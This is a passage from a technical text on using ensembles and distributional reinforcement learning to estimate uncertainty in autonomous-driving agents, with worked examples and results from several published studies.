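To save computation, ensemble members often learn from a shared pool of experience. If ten members take turns driving, each produces only about a tenth of the data it trains on. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found that learning mostly from other members' data can make individual members considerably worse than an agent trained alone.

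They attribute the loss to the small share of data that each member generates itself, and to the difficulty of learning from other members' behaviour. Suppose one member wrongly believes that it can pass a lorry on the right. If it drove every rollout, it would soon crash and correct the estimate. If the other nine members do most of the driving and never pass on the right, the pool contains few records that could correct it. Members that differ more generate less of the data needed to correct one another's mistakes.

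Lin and colleagues tried a larger memory, which did not reliably solve the problem, and a smaller ensemble, which lost some of the advantages of having one. They had more success with *cross-ensemble representation learning*, in which each member also learns to predict the other members' value estimates. These extra predictions are used only to train the member's internal layers to represent features that are relevant to the other members' strategies, which helps it learn from their data. The experiments covered Atari games and simulated robot control, so the size of the effect in driving is unknown.

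Weaker members may be acceptable when a search needs only one success. If sharing data cut each agent's chance of solving a case from 10 to 6 per cent, ten agents would still find a solution 46 per cent of the time. Each agent's chance would have to fall to about 1 per cent before the ensemble did no better than a single agent that didn't share data. This calculation assumes that the agents fail independently, which is less likely when they learn from the same records.

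Engineers can avoid the curse by giving each agent its own simulator and memory. Each agent then learns from its own mistakes, but the full ensemble needs ten times as much simulation, and one agent's discoveries no longer help the others. The agents could share only their successful rollouts, which would spread useful discoveries while most of each agent's data still came from its own driving.

### One policy with many driving styles

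Engineers can also get varied behaviour from a single network by including a description of how it should drive in the input. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained such a policy in a simulator called Gigaflow using *self-play*, in which the agent learns by driving among copies of itself.

For each vehicle, the simulator randomly chooses a size, a set of handling characteristics and a weight for each part of the reward, such as reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to the centre of the lane and stopping at red lights. The network receives these settings for the vehicle it is controlling but not for the others. Some vehicles therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. All of them use the same network of six million parameters, which trains on their combined experience.

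Because one network controls every vehicle, the simulator can calculate actions for millions of them at once. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres and takes less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the reported cost of under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs at most about $8,000.

Even in this traffic, most steps are uneventful, so the training program discards up to 80 per cent of them and keeps those where the result of an action was much better or worse than the value estimate. This partly addresses the curse of rarity because ordinary driving no longer dominates the updates, but it can only select dangerous moments that the simulator has already produced.

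A single agent can also gain a lot from more practice. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 5 billion training steps, vehicles in the leftmost lane usually failed to get through, but after 100 billion steps all the vehicles got through reliably. Ten agents trained for 5 billion steps each would have had half as much practice in total, and might all have failed in the left lane. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe et al., 2026) likewise reports that the performance of driving models that use camera images rose in proportion to the amount of self-play.

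Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who developed the policy, tested it on recorded scenes that it had not trained on. In nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving logs, it collided in 15 of 1,118 scenes. They attributed nine of these collisions to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two to other vehicles that ran red lights. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and they judged that it could have avoided five. All the tests were in simulation, and the policy received the positions of nearby vehicles as data instead of detecting them in camera images.

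Self-play is limited as a source of hard cases because copies of one policy may settle into habits that work only among themselves. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding road users that the policy does not control. Its simulator, developed at the company Applied Intuition, takes road layouts from real maps and fills them with randomly generated traffic. Some vehicles follow simple rules with cautious or assertive settings. The simulator also creates construction zones, groups of crashed vehicles and pedestrians who cross outside marked crossings. As in Gigaflow, each learning vehicle has its own randomly chosen reward weights and handling.

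The resulting policy has about 3.5 million parameters and uses no recordings of human driving. It scored 94.19 out of 100 on a standard set of nuPlan scenes, slightly above the 93.8 reported for Gigaflow. On 80 scenes from InterPlan, which alters recorded scenes to include accident sites, roadworks, jaywalkers and difficult overtaking, it scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner and 42.1 for an earlier policy trained by reinforcement learning.

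These scores combine safety with progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. On a larger set of 335 InterPlan scenes, the policy was apparently better at avoiding collisions than at making progress, scoring 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 67.1 for progress along the route. Wu and colleagues note that the InterPlan scenes resemble those in training, so the test provides less evidence about how the policy handles kinds of danger absent from training. They also chose reward and handling settings to suit each benchmark, although they used the same trained network for both.

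For each hard case, engineers could run a policy like this under ten different settings and keep any safe rollouts. The car might stop in time under a setting that penalises hard braking less, or swerve under one that gives less weight to lane position. This would provide much of the variety of an ensemble without training ten networks. Neither project compared this method with ten separately trained agents on the same cases, so nobody knows how many solutions it would miss.

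The attempts would also be less independent than those of separate agents. All the settings use the same parameters, so an error in how the network represents a partly hidden pedestrian could affect all ten rollouts. When a cautious setting brakes while an assertive one swerves, the difference may come only from the priorities they encode, so it would not show that the network lacked experience. Separate networks with the same reward are therefore still useful for measuring epistemic uncertainty, even if one network can supply most of the variety for the search.

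### Searching for action sequences directly

Engineers can also look for safe manoeuvres without using trained agents. *Fuzzing*, a technique from software testing, runs a program on many altered inputs to see what goes wrong. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) used it to alter sequences of actions, then repaired a faulty policy using the successful ones. They tested this on four levels of the video game Super Mario Bros. and some simple grid mazes, but not on driving.

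The process starts with a program searching for one complete solution. It tries actions one after another, and each time the character dies, the program goes back and tries something else. The points it returns to are useful as hard test cases because some actions from there lead to death, and the search has found at least one that leads to safety. This part of the method comes from *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022).

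The fuzzing program then varies the solution. It keeps a population of 100 action sequences and changes them over 50 generations by adding, removing or replacing actions, and by joining the beginning of one sequence to the end of another. It favours sequences that earn a high reward or reach new states. The preference for new states provides variety, much as differences between members do in an ensemble. The search takes 5,000 rollouts per level.

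To test a trained policy, the program brings the game to each dangerous point and lets the policy take over. Where the policy fails, the program collects actions from successful sequences that passed nearby. It then retrains the policy on a mix of these actions and the policy's own experience. The share of collected actions rises gradually from zero to one half so that the policy does not change too abruptly.

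On the third level, one round of repair reduced test failures almost to zero, but the policy still earned a low reward because it was dying at a point the tests did not cover. After the researchers added successful sequences from that point and repaired the policy again, its reward rose and test failures stayed low. On the fourth level, the first repair fixed most of the original failures but introduced new ones, and overall safety fell. After the second repair, only one test still failed, in three of five runs. For comparison, Tappler and colleagues gave the original policy extra training with the same total number of rollouts. The extra training did not make the policy safer on the third level and could make it less safe on the fourth.

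Targeted demonstrations thus worked better than extra undirected practice, and obtaining them did not require training an ensemble. Demonstrations also helped agents learn from scratch. On the second and third levels, which require precise jumps, an agent without demonstrations made hardly any progress, while one that trained on fuzzed sequences learned to play both. Fifty human demonstrations per level gave slightly better results on three levels and faster learning on the remaining one.

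This search would be harder in driving. The game agent could only run and jump to the right, whereas a car can combine many degrees of steering and braking. Other road users also react, so a fixed sequence of actions that avoids a collision once may fail if another car brakes slightly later, a change that an agent's policy can adjust to. Fuzzing therefore seems most useful for short emergencies in which the other vehicles follow set paths, as in many altered recordings. The sequences it finds also lack value estimates, so engineers can't tell from them how much experience supports each action.

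## Turning disagreement into a measure of uncertainty

To use the spread of an ensemble's value estimates as a sign of inexperience, engineers have to reduce the spread to a number and distinguish inexperience from chance.

### The spread of value estimates

Suppose a car reaches a junction where a parked van blocks the view of the cross traffic. Five members estimate the value of waiting at 8.1, 7.9, 8.0, 8.2 and 7.8, and the value of going at 12, 3, 10, 5 and 11. Going has the higher average, 8.2 against 8.0, so an agent that compares only averages will go.

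The *variance* is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. For going, the distances are 3.8, 5.2, 1.8, 3.2 and 2.8, which gives a variance of about 12.6. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, about 3.5 for going and 0.14 for waiting. The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation divided by the mean, about 0.43 for going and 0.018 for waiting. If engineers rule out every action with a coefficient above 0.02, the car waits.

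The coefficient of variation doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward doubles both the standard deviation and the mean. But it becomes unstable when the mean is close to zero. Estimates of 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, 0 and −0.1 are within 0.3 of one another, yet their coefficient is nearly 6. A negative mean makes the coefficient negative, so the action counts as certain enough under any positive threshold unless engineers ignore the sign.

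A large mean can also hide disagreement. If every estimate for going were 200 points higher, the coefficient would fall from 0.43 to 0.017 and the car would go, although the members would disagree as much as before. Hard cases are likely to cause problems too, because collision penalties pull the estimates towards zero and below, where the coefficient is also unreliable. The standard deviation avoids these problems, but engineers have to choose a new threshold whenever they rescale the rewards.

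Engineers can also measure uncertainty by comparing predictions that don't involve rewards. In *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), for example, the ensemble members predict what the car will observe next, and the differences between their predictions measure the uncertainty.

### Ten members on a highway

In an early driving study, *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) used the coefficient of variation to measure uncertainty. They trained an ensemble of ten members, using the bootstrapped Q-learning with random priors described earlier, to drive a 16-metre truck and trailer on a simulated one-way highway with three lanes. Each run lasted up to 100 seconds and included 25 cars with desired speeds between 15 and 35 metres per second. Slow cars started ahead of the truck and fast ones behind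 it.

The agent chose one of ten actions every second. Nine combined a lane choice (stay, left or right) with a small change in speed or none, and the tenth was to brake hard at 4 m/s². The agent earned a positive reward each second for making progress, and lost 10 points for colliding, leaving the road, driving too close to another vehicle or forcing one to brake sharply. The steady positive rewards probably kept the value estimates well above zero, where the coefficient of variation works best.

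Hoel and colleagues compared the ensemble with SUMO's built-in driver model and a *deep Q-network* (DQN), a single network that learns one value estimate for each action. In traffic similar to the training traffic, the ensemble and the DQN soon completed all 100 test runs without a collision, although the DQN had occasional collisions later in training. Both eventually earned more reward than the built-in driver, and the ensemble performed slightly better and more consistently than the DQN.

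To choose a limit, they tracked the coefficient for the chosen actions in these familiar test runs. It settled at about 0.01 after four million training steps, with little variation, so they set the limit at 0.02. After training, the agent chose the action with the highest average value among those whose coefficient was below the limit. If every action exceeded the limit, the agent stayed in its lane and braked hard.

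They then staged situations missing from the training. With oncoming traffic, the coefficient was consistently above 0.2, ten times the limit. In another test, a vehicle was stopped 300 metres ahead, and slower traffic in the next lane prevented the truck from changing lanes. The DQN braked too late and hit the stopped vehicle. The ensemble also gave its highest average value to keeping its speed, which would have caused a collision. But the coefficient passed the limit as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, and the truck braked in time, since stopping from 25 metres per second at 4 m/s² takes about 78 metres.

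In the last test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second, nearly 200 kilometres per hour. A slow vehicle ahead gave the truck a reason to overtake. The DQN changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble also preferred to change lanes, but the coefficient for that action was above 0.025. The coefficient for staying in the lane and braking gently was about 0.015, so the truck did that and overtook after the fast car passed.

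In both collisions, the ensemble's preferred action was as dangerous as the DQN's, and only the uncertainty limit prevented the crash. However, the evidence comes from a few staged situations, and Hoel and colleagues did not report collision rates for unfamiliar traffic. The margin was also small in the fast-car test, where a limit of 0.03 might have let the truck change lanes.

### Predicting a range of returns

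A value estimate is an average, so it can't show how much an action's outcome varies. In *distributional reinforcement learning*, the agent predicts the whole distribution of *returns*, where a return is the total discounted reward from one rollout. Suppose going has a 90 per cent chance of a return of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of a crash, with a return of −10. The average is 8, the same as for an action that always returns 8, but the distributions are very different.

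One way to represent a distribution is by its *quantiles*. The return falls below its 5 per cent quantile about 5 per cent of the time. An *implicit quantile network* (IQN) receives the state and a number τ between 0 and 1, and outputs the corresponding quantile of the return for each action. In this example, the network should output −10 when τ is 0.05 and 10 when τ is 0.5.

Training works much as in Q-learning, except that the program penalises overestimates and underestimates differently, so the network learns a quantile instead of an average. For the 10 per cent quantile, the penalty for an overestimate is nine times that for an underestimate of the same size. The average penalty is therefore lowest when about nine outcomes in ten exceed the prediction.

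The distribution also allows the agent to choose actions by their worst outcomes. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return in the worst share *q* of cases:

CVaR(*q*) = (1/*q*) × the integral of *Z*(τ) from τ = 0 to τ = *q*,

where *Z*(τ) is the τ quantile of the return. When *q* is 1, this is the ordinary average. When *q* is 0.25, the worst 25 of every 100 rollouts in the example contain 10 crashes and 15 safe crossings, so the CVaR is (10 × −10 + 15 × 10) ÷ 25, or 2. If waiting always returns 6, an agent that maximises average return will go, because 8 is more than 6, and one that maximises CVaR will wait.

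### Separating chance from inexperience

If every ensemble member predicts a distribution of returns, the variance splits into one part for chance and another for inexperience. Imagine picking a member *k* at random and drawing a return *Z* from its predicted distribution. Let μₖ be the mean of that member's distribution and μ the average of all the members' means. Then

*Z* − μ = (*Z* − μₖ) + (μₖ − μ).

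Squaring both sides and averaging gives the total variance on the left. On the right are the averages of (*Z* − μₖ)², of (μₖ − μ)² and of 2(*Z* − μₖ)(μₖ − μ). The average of the product is zero because, for any one member, μₖ − μ is a fixed number and *Z* − μₖ averages zero. So

total variance = average variance within members + variance between members' means.

Statisticians call this the *law of total variance*. The variance within members estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between their means estimates epistemic uncertainty.

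Suppose all ten members of an ensemble predict a 90 per cent chance of a return of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of a return of −10. The variance within each member is 36 and the variance between their means is 0, so all the uncertainty comes from chance. In another ensemble, nine members are certain of a return of 10 and one is certain of −10. The variance within each member is then 0 and the variance between their means is 36. The combined prediction is the same in both ensembles, but further practice can reduce only the uncertainty in the second.

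Published systems calculate the two parts in slightly different ways, and the difference can matter. Suppose one member predicts that going always returns 8, and another predicts a return of 0 or 16 with equal probability. Both means are 8, so the formula above gives an epistemic variance of 0 and an aleatoric variance of 32. But the members disagree about how risky going is, and more experience could show which prediction is right.

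*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that compares the members quantile by quantile. The two members predict 8 and 0 in the lower half of the distribution, and 8 and 16 in the upper half. The variance between them is 16 in each half, so the epistemic variance is 16. Their average prediction is 4 in the lower half and 12 in the upper half, which gives an aleatoric variance of 16. The total is again 32, but this version attributes half of the uncertainty to inexperience.

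### Ensemble Quantile Networks

A year after the highway study, Hoel and colleagues combined the ensemble with distributional learning in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (EQN), the method used in the junction experiment described earlier. Each of the ten ensemble members is an implicit quantile network.

The truck follows the agent's choice if two variances are both below their thresholds. The epistemic variance is the variance between the members' mean returns, and the aleatoric variance is the variance across the quantiles of the members' averaged prediction. In the example with returns of 8 and of 0 or 16, the epistemic variance would be 0 and the aleatoric variance 16, so half of the total variance would appear in neither. If either variance is too high, the truck stops before the junction if it still can, and otherwise follows the agent's choice anyway. Variance suits this task better than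 the coefficient of variation, because the rewards range from −10 to 10 and many value estimates could be close to zero.

The earlier account of this experiment covered light traffic, with a car arriving about once every ten seconds. In the main comparison, one arrived about every two seconds. The truck could not know whether an approaching car would turn right or drive straight across. All the agents faced the same 1,000 test runs, and the results below are averages over five separately trained versions of each agent. The thresholds are standard deviations.

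| Agent | Setting | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | none | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Single IQN | average return | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Single IQN | CVaR, worst half | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| Single IQN | CVaR, worst tenth | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| Single IQN | aleatoric threshold 2.0 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| Ten members without distributions | no threshold | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| EQN | no threshold | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
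| EQN | aleatoric threshold 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN | aleatoric threshold 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN | aleatoric 1.5, epistemic 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Even without thresholds, EQN had less than a quarter of the DQN's collisions and crossed almost as quickly. The lower thresholds reduced collisions further but made the truck wait longer. Adding the epistemic threshold eliminated the last few collisions and added less than two seconds, whereas tightening the aleatoric threshold enough to do the same added 24 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some situations leading to collisions were so rare in training that the ensemble members still disagreed about them. However, the epistemic threshold prevented only about three collisions per 1,000 runs, and even no collisions in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

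To test unfamiliar situations, they raised the top speed of the cross traffic in steps from 15 to 25 metres per second. The truck started close to the junction with a clear view, so chance had little effect on the outcome. Without a threshold on epistemic uncertainty, collisions rose considerably as the traffic got faster. With a strict threshold, collisions stayed close to zero, but the truck more often failed to cross within the time limit.

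The number of ensemble members and the strength of their random priors had little effect on driving in familiar traffic. They mattered much more for detecting the fast cars, because a small ensemble or weak priors produced too little disagreement. Engineers who choose these settings by performance in ordinary traffic could end up with an ensemble that drives well but measures uncertainty badly. Estimating uncertainty also lengthened training, which on a desktop computer took 12 hours for the DQN, 24 for the single IQN, 72 for the ensemble without distributions and 96 for EQN.

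Engineers can adjust the thresholds after training, but changing the CVaR share *q* requires retraining, because the predicted distributions hold only if the agent keeps acting as it did in training. Suppose a bold agent creeps up to the junction and then usually drives across without looking. Its predictions for creeping forward include the resulting crashes. If engineers then make it choose actions by their worst outcomes, it may not creep forward at all, even though creeping forward would be safe if it then stopped and looked.

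### Measuring the worst outcomes

Later systems changed both the measures and the thresholds. Abouelazm and colleagues tested two measures of epistemic uncertainty. One is the *Wasserstein distance* between members' predictions, which is the average absolute difference between their quantiles. In the example where one member predicts a return of 8 and another predicts 0 or 16, the distance is 8, so it reflects their disagreement about risk even though their means are equal. The other is the variance of the members' CVaR estimates, which focuses on disagreement about bad outcomes.

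Both measures are averaged over all the available actions to estimate how well the agent knows the situation as a whole. As a result, disagreement about an action the agent would never choose raises the estimated uncertainty, and agreement about the other actions can hide disagreement about the chosen one. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty uses only the lower part of the chosen action's return distribution.

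The thresholds are percentiles of recently measured uncertainty, so they fall as the agent learns. This avoids guessing a suitable number in advance. But because the thresholds are relative, some situations will always rank among the most uncertain, even if the agent has plenty of experience of all of them.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, apply the variance split to the worst quarter of each member's distribution. With five members, the two parts are

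epistemic variance = variance between members of CVaR(0.25),

aleatoric variance = average over members of the variance within their own worst quarter.

The sum is the variance of a return drawn from the worst quarter of a randomly chosen member's return distribution. In the example where all members predict a 10 per cent chance of a crash, crashes make up 40 per cent of the worst quarter, so the aleatoric variance is 400 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 96, compared with 36 for the whole distribution.

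Variance measures how much outcomes differ, not how bad they are, so engineers who use only variance to detect danger can miss it. If the members all predict a 30 per cent chance of a crash, the worst quarter of outcomes consists entirely of crashes and its variance is zero. The CVaR is then −10, so an agent that chooses actions by CVaR would still avoid going if it had a better option.

Li and colleagues train the agent to maximise the average of the members' CVaR estimates. They then pass its steering and acceleration through a safety filter, which makes the smallest change needed to satisfy a set of rules about distances to vehicles and road edges. The rules tighten as the combined uncertainty grows. They are looser than normal below the 95th percentile of measured uncertainty and tighter above it, and they tighten twice as fast beyond the 97.5th. Li and colleagues adjust the rules gradually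 instead of switching to a backup at a fixed threshold, because they consider such thresholds too dependent on the scenario and on manual choices.

In simulations of junctions without traffic lights, one version of the framework had collisions or other violations in 4.5 per cent of runs in ordinary traffic, compared with 21.1 per cent for a standard reinforcement-learning agent and 11.5 per cent for the best of the earlier safety methods. For left turns in traffic 50 per cent denser, the rates were 7.9 per cent for this version and 35.3 per cent for the standard agent. This version drove more slowly than most of the alternatives.

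Removing the filter raised violations to 10.1 per cent in ordinary traffic and 15.5 per cent in dense traffic, so much of the improvement over the standard agent came from the way the ensemble learned and chose actions. With a filter that lacked the uncertainty adjustment, the car committed few violations but failed to make enough progress in more than 80 per cent of runs. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the adjustment. But the adjusted filter loosens the rules most of the time, and they did not test a filter loosened by a constant amount, so the comparison doesn't show how much the uncertainty measure itself contributed.

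Increasing the ensemble from three members to five improved the results, but seven or ten members brought no consistent gain. An extremely small CVaR share made the agent so pessimistic that it froze in normal traffic. Apart from tests in denser traffic, the main evidence on unfamiliar situations is one run in which three crashed vehicles blocked the car's path. The uncertainty rose sharply near the obstruction, and the car slowed down and drove around it.

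### Checking predicted risks in the simulator

The variance split is useful only if the predicted distributions match what happens. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested this on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with three kinds of distributional agent, including implicit quantile networks. He looked for states in which an agent predicted a risk trade-off between its two best actions, with neither better at every quantile. He then ran 2,000 rollouts for each action from saved copies of each state.

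The simulated outcomes contradicted 40 to 95 per cent of the strongest predicted trade-offs, depending on the game and the kind of agent. Almost none of the predictions passed a test for a real trade-off, and training an ensemble did not solve the problem.

The same agents can learn real risks in some settings. In a simple corridor where the agent repeatedly chose between a safe reward and a coin toss with the same average reward, Prasad confirmed 97 per cent of the predicted trade-offs. The games may contain few trade-offs for an agent to learn. A junction with hidden traffic is more like the corridor, because going is a gamble. In the experiment by Hoel and colleagues, the single IQN with an aleatoric threshold of 2.0 collided in 0.2 per cent of runs, against 1.5 per cent for the ensemble without distributions, and took only about a second longer to cross. This is some evidence that its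 predictions identified dangerous moments rather than just making the truck wait more.

Engineers can run the same check on a hard case, since they already have it in a simulator. They restart the case many times for each action, using a new random seed each time, and compare the returns with the predictions. In Prasad's first attempt, the saved copies of the game included its random-number generator, so every rollout repeated the same future and all the predicted risk appeared to be false.

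### Choosing what to practise

In both of their studies, Hoel and colleagues suggest using epistemic uncertainty to direct further training, but they did not try it. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues used it to choose which stored experiences an agent learns from. Many agents learn most often from the experiences with the largest prediction errors, which works badly when outcomes depend on chance. If an agent correctly estimates the value of going as 8, a safe crossing still produces an error of 2 and a crash an error of 18, so the agent keeps returning to crashes from which it has little left to learn.

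Their method, *uncertainty prioritised experience replay*, gives each record the priority

½ log(1 + *E*/*A*),

where *E* is the epistemic variance plus the squared distance between the members' average estimate and the training target, and *A* is the aleatoric variance. The formula comes from calculating how much one more observation would reduce uncertainty about an average. If *E* is 4 and *A* is 1, the priority is about 0.80. If *A* is 36, the priority falls to about 0.05, because a single noisy outcome provides little information.

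The squared distance covers cases where all the members agree but are wrong. If every member values an action at 8 and the target is 2, their disagreement is zero but *E* is 36. But the target comes from one recorded outcome, so the distance also partly reflects chance. In the junction example, with *A* at 36, a crash record would have a priority of about 1.15 even though the estimate is correct.

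On 57 Atari games, an ensemble of ten that used these priorities had a higher median score than an otherwise identical ensemble that used prediction errors. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues trained each agent only three times per game and did not test driving. In the hard-case process, the same ratio could help engineers choose which situations the agents practise next. It would favour situations where the members disagree and chance has little effect on the outcome, such as the stopped vehicle on the highway, over ones where the members already agree on the odds.

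## Acting on disagreement, and when it misleads

When the members of an ensemble disagree, the car can drive more cautiously or hand control to another system, such as an emergency-braking program or, in R2SE, a specialist network. During training, an agent can also query an expert about what to do. Each response helps only if disagreement is a reasonable guide to danger, which isn't guaranteed.

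### Planning for the most pessimistic prediction

In the junction experiment by Hoel and colleagues, the truck either followed the agent or stopped. *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that becomes more cautious gradually, without a threshold.

The members of its ensemble predict traffic instead of driving. Each is a neural network that estimates where the surrounding vehicles will be a tenth of a second later, and each trains on its own random sample of recorded drives. Ten times a second, the planner considers ten plans. Nine are smooth paths with different speeds and positions across the road, and the tenth is to stop as soon as possible. To choose between them, the planner

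1. simulates each plan several times with each traffic model and averages the total reward, which gives one predicted return for every pair of plan and model;
2. keeps the lowest predicted return for each plan;
3. carries out the plan whose lowest return is the highest.

In symbols, it picks the plan π that gives

max over π of the min over *k* of *Q*ₖ(π),

where *Q*ₖ(π) is the return that traffic model *k* predicts for the plan.

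The rewards in this system are all penalties. The car loses points for jerky movement, straying from the route and missing the target speed of 30 km/h, and it loses 500 points for a collision. Suppose five models predict returns of −10, −10, −11, −12 and −90 for turning left at once, with the −90 coming from a model in which the oncoming car sometimes speeds up. All five predict −40 for braking. A planner that used averages would turn, because the average for turning is about −27. This planner compares the lowest returns instead, so it brakes to avoid the −90. If more data made the fifth model agree with the others, the lowest return for turning would rise to about −12 and the car would turn.

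The planner adds caution for disagreement between models, but not for chance. Step 1 averages over repeated simulations, so a collision risk that every model predicts counts only in proportion to its probability.

Zhou and colleagues tested the planner on a left turn across traffic at one junction in the CARLA simulator, with 300 starting arrangements of the other vehicles. One arrangement had 218 training runs, another had 17, and some had none. Each planner then drove every arrangement 50 times.

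| Planner | Runs without a collision | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| One traffic model | 96.6% | 4.95 m/s |
| Two models | 99.2% | 4.57 m/s |
| Five models | 100% | 3.95 m/s |
| Ten models | 100% | 3.40 m/s |
| Twenty models | 100% | 3.19 m/s |
| Fixed maximum caution | 100% | 1.02 m/s |

The planner with fixed maximum caution avoids every position another vehicle could physically reach. Planners with smaller fixed margins fell between the two extremes, and became safer only by driving more slowly everywhere. The planner that used five traffic models was as safe as the one with maximum caution and drove nearly four times as fast.

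Increasing the ensemble from five models to twenty made the car 19 per cent slower but prevented no further collisions. Adding a model can lower the minimum in step 2 but never raise it, so enlarging the ensemble to estimate uncertainty better also makes the car more cautious and therefore slower.

Zhou and colleagues report that the five-model planner averaged 4.9 metres per second in typical cases and 1.6 in rare ones, which suggests that it slowed down mainly where data were scarce. However, no single division of the 300 cases into typical and rare fits the overall averages for the different planners, so the overall averages are safer to compare than the separate ones.

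The test excluded unavoidable collisions, and the design assumes that the most cautious plan is always safe. The rare cases were also new arrangements of cars at a familiar junction, a milder test than a new kind of event. Planning for the worst prediction can also leave a car stuck. Zhou and colleagues accept this in rare cases because the planner keeps updating its estimates and moves off once the models agree that it can.

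### A rally car that learned outdoors

Almost all the evidence on ensembles in driving comes from simulation. In *RACER*, however, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a physical, one-tenth-scale remote-controlled rally car from scratch to drive a figure-of-eight course outdoors as fast as possible.

Each member of the ensemble predicts a distribution of returns. The program pools these distributions and trains the car to maximise the pool's CVaR, which is the average of the worst outcomes. Suppose four of five members predict a return of 10 with certainty and the fifth predicts an even chance of 10 or −10. The pool then has a 10 per cent chance of −10, so the average of its worst tenth is −10. Li and colleagues, who average the members' separate CVaR estimates, would get 6. Pooling makes the car more cautious when members disagree, because the worst tenth can come entirely from the member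 that predicts the lowest returns. In one simulated rollover, only one member predicted that the car might overturn. The average prediction stayed high, but the CVaR dropped sharply.

The car also starts with a low speed limit, which training raises as long as going faster has a better CVaR. An extra training term spreads out the predictions for speeds above the limit, so that speeds the car has never tried look uncertain.

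The car failed twice during training, both times below 2 metres per second, and ended up driving at 3.32 metres per second. With a standard reinforcement-learning method, it failed four times, twice above 2 metres per second, and ended up at 2.92. Six failures are too few to prove much, but simulations gave similar results. Over 250,000 training steps on flat ground, the simulated car rolled over 69 times on average, compared with 122 times without the parts that handle epistemic uncertainty and 287 times with the standard method. On bumpy ground the figures were 100, 165 and 363. The removed parts include both the ensemble and the term that spreads out predictions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the ensemble's contribution.

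Stachowicz and Levine wanted fewer crashes during training, partly because crashes interrupt learning. They caution that the method doesn't provide the kind of safety constraint a full-size car would need. It also requires a type of action known from the start to be fairly safe. Driving slowly is such an action for a small car on open ground, but it is less reliably safe in the middle of a junction.

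### Asking an expert during training

Abouelazm and colleagues let an agent ask an expert for help while it learns to cross junctions without traffic lights in CARLA. The agent receives a camera image, a laser-scanner map and the car's motion. It controls only the acceleration, while a separate program steers along the route. The expert is CARLA's built-in traffic controller, which follows fixed rules and has the exact position of every vehicle.

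The agent asks for help when its epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty exceeds a threshold, set for each as a percentile of its recent values. If that were the 90th percentile and uncertainty held steady, each measure would exceed its threshold in about 10 per cent of steps, so the agent would ask for help in about 10 to 20 per cent. Abouelazm and colleagues expect requests to become rarer as the agent grows more confident, but a percentile threshold alone would have that effect only while uncertainty is still falling.

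Most earlier methods gave advice for one step at a time, which shows the agent only a fragment of a manoeuvre. Here the expert drives for several steps in a row, and the agent then has to drive alone for a set number of steps before it can ask again. An optional rule can end the advice early. At each step, the program estimates the probability *P* that the agent's preferred action has a better CVaR than the expert's, and returns control to the agent if

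*P* > λρ*ᵗ*,

where *t* is the number of steps the expert has driven, and λ and ρ are constants. With invented settings of 0.9 for λ and 0.8 for ρ, the required probability falls from 90 per cent at the start to 37 per cent after four steps. By then the agent could take over even when its own action was probably the worse one.

The expert's actions earn the same rewards as the agent's, with no bonus for coming from the expert, so the agent is free to do better than the expert. But the expert's privileged information can still cause a problem. If the expert pulls out from behind a parked van because it has data showing an empty road, the agent's memory will contain a record of pulling out without a view of the road and succeeding.

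Abouelazm and colleagues tested the trained agents, without the expert, at three junctions not used in training, with traffic at 75 or 100 per cent of the simulator's capacity. The table shows the share of successful crossings when the CVaR estimates were used to measure epistemic uncertainty.

| Training | Success, 75% traffic | Success, full traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 67.0% | 55.3% |
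| Advice for 1 step, pause for 1 | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Advice for 5, pause for 5 | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Advice for 10, pause for 20 | 65.9% | 53.4% |
| 5 and 5, larger advice budget | 64.2% | 47.1% |
| 5 and 5, larger budget, early ending | 72.1% | 59.3% |

For the first three kinds of advice in the table, total advice was limited to 50 per cent of training steps. Raising the limit to 75 per cent made the agent perform worse than one trained without an expert, presumably because it got too little practice driving alone. Ending advice early recovered most of the lost performance.

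The best setting gained 5 to 7 percentage points over training without an expert. Each setting had three training runs, and the standard deviation across runs was about as large as the gain, so the gain is plausible but uncertain. In more than a quarter of attempts, the agent still collided, left the road or ran out of time. The experiment also had no agent that received the same amount of advice at random moments, so it's hard to tell whether the timing of the advice mattered or only the expert's driving.

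### When the members agree and are all wrong

Training pushes the members of an ensemble apart only in certain respects, usually their starting parameters and their samples of experience. They have nearly everything else in common. Member *k*'s value estimate can be written as

*Q*ₖ = true value + *b* + *e*ₖ,

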